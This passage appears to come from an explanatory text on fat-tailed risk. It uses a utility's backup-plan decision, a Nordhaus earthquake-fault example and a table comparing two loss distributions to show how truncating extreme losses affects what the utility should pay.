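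Any such limit is a form of timidity and could exclude a real catastrophe, so the utility should test how much its decision depends on the limit. Nordhaus suggests a way to do this, using the example of building near an earthquake fault. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then include those with a chance of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault levels off, the extreme tail has only a limited effect on the decision, but if the distance keeps growing, there is no best distance.

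The utility can do the same with the size of the loss. The table shows what the backup plan is worth each year, in millions, when p is 1.5% and the plan prevents 90% of the damage. In the middle column, damage follows the power law used above. In the last column, damage starts at 100 million, and doubling the size of a loss only halves the chance of exceeding it.

| Largest loss counted | Chance shrinks with the square of the loss | Chance shrinks in proportion to the loss |
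|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 100 billion | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 1 trillion | 5.4 | 12.4 |

The plan costs 5 million. In the middle column, the utility should buy it, and counting losses above 100 billion makes hardly any difference. In the last column, the plan's value rises by 3.1 million with every row, so the most the utility should pay depends on the largest loss it counts.

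The utility should also compare the policies directly instead of calculating a separate worst case for each. If outages above 10 billion would also destroy the generators, the plan saves nothing in them, and the last column stops at 6.2 million. Minimax regret already includes this comparison as long as expected losses are finite. A model could then keep generating larger disasters of that kind without changing what the utility should pay for backup.
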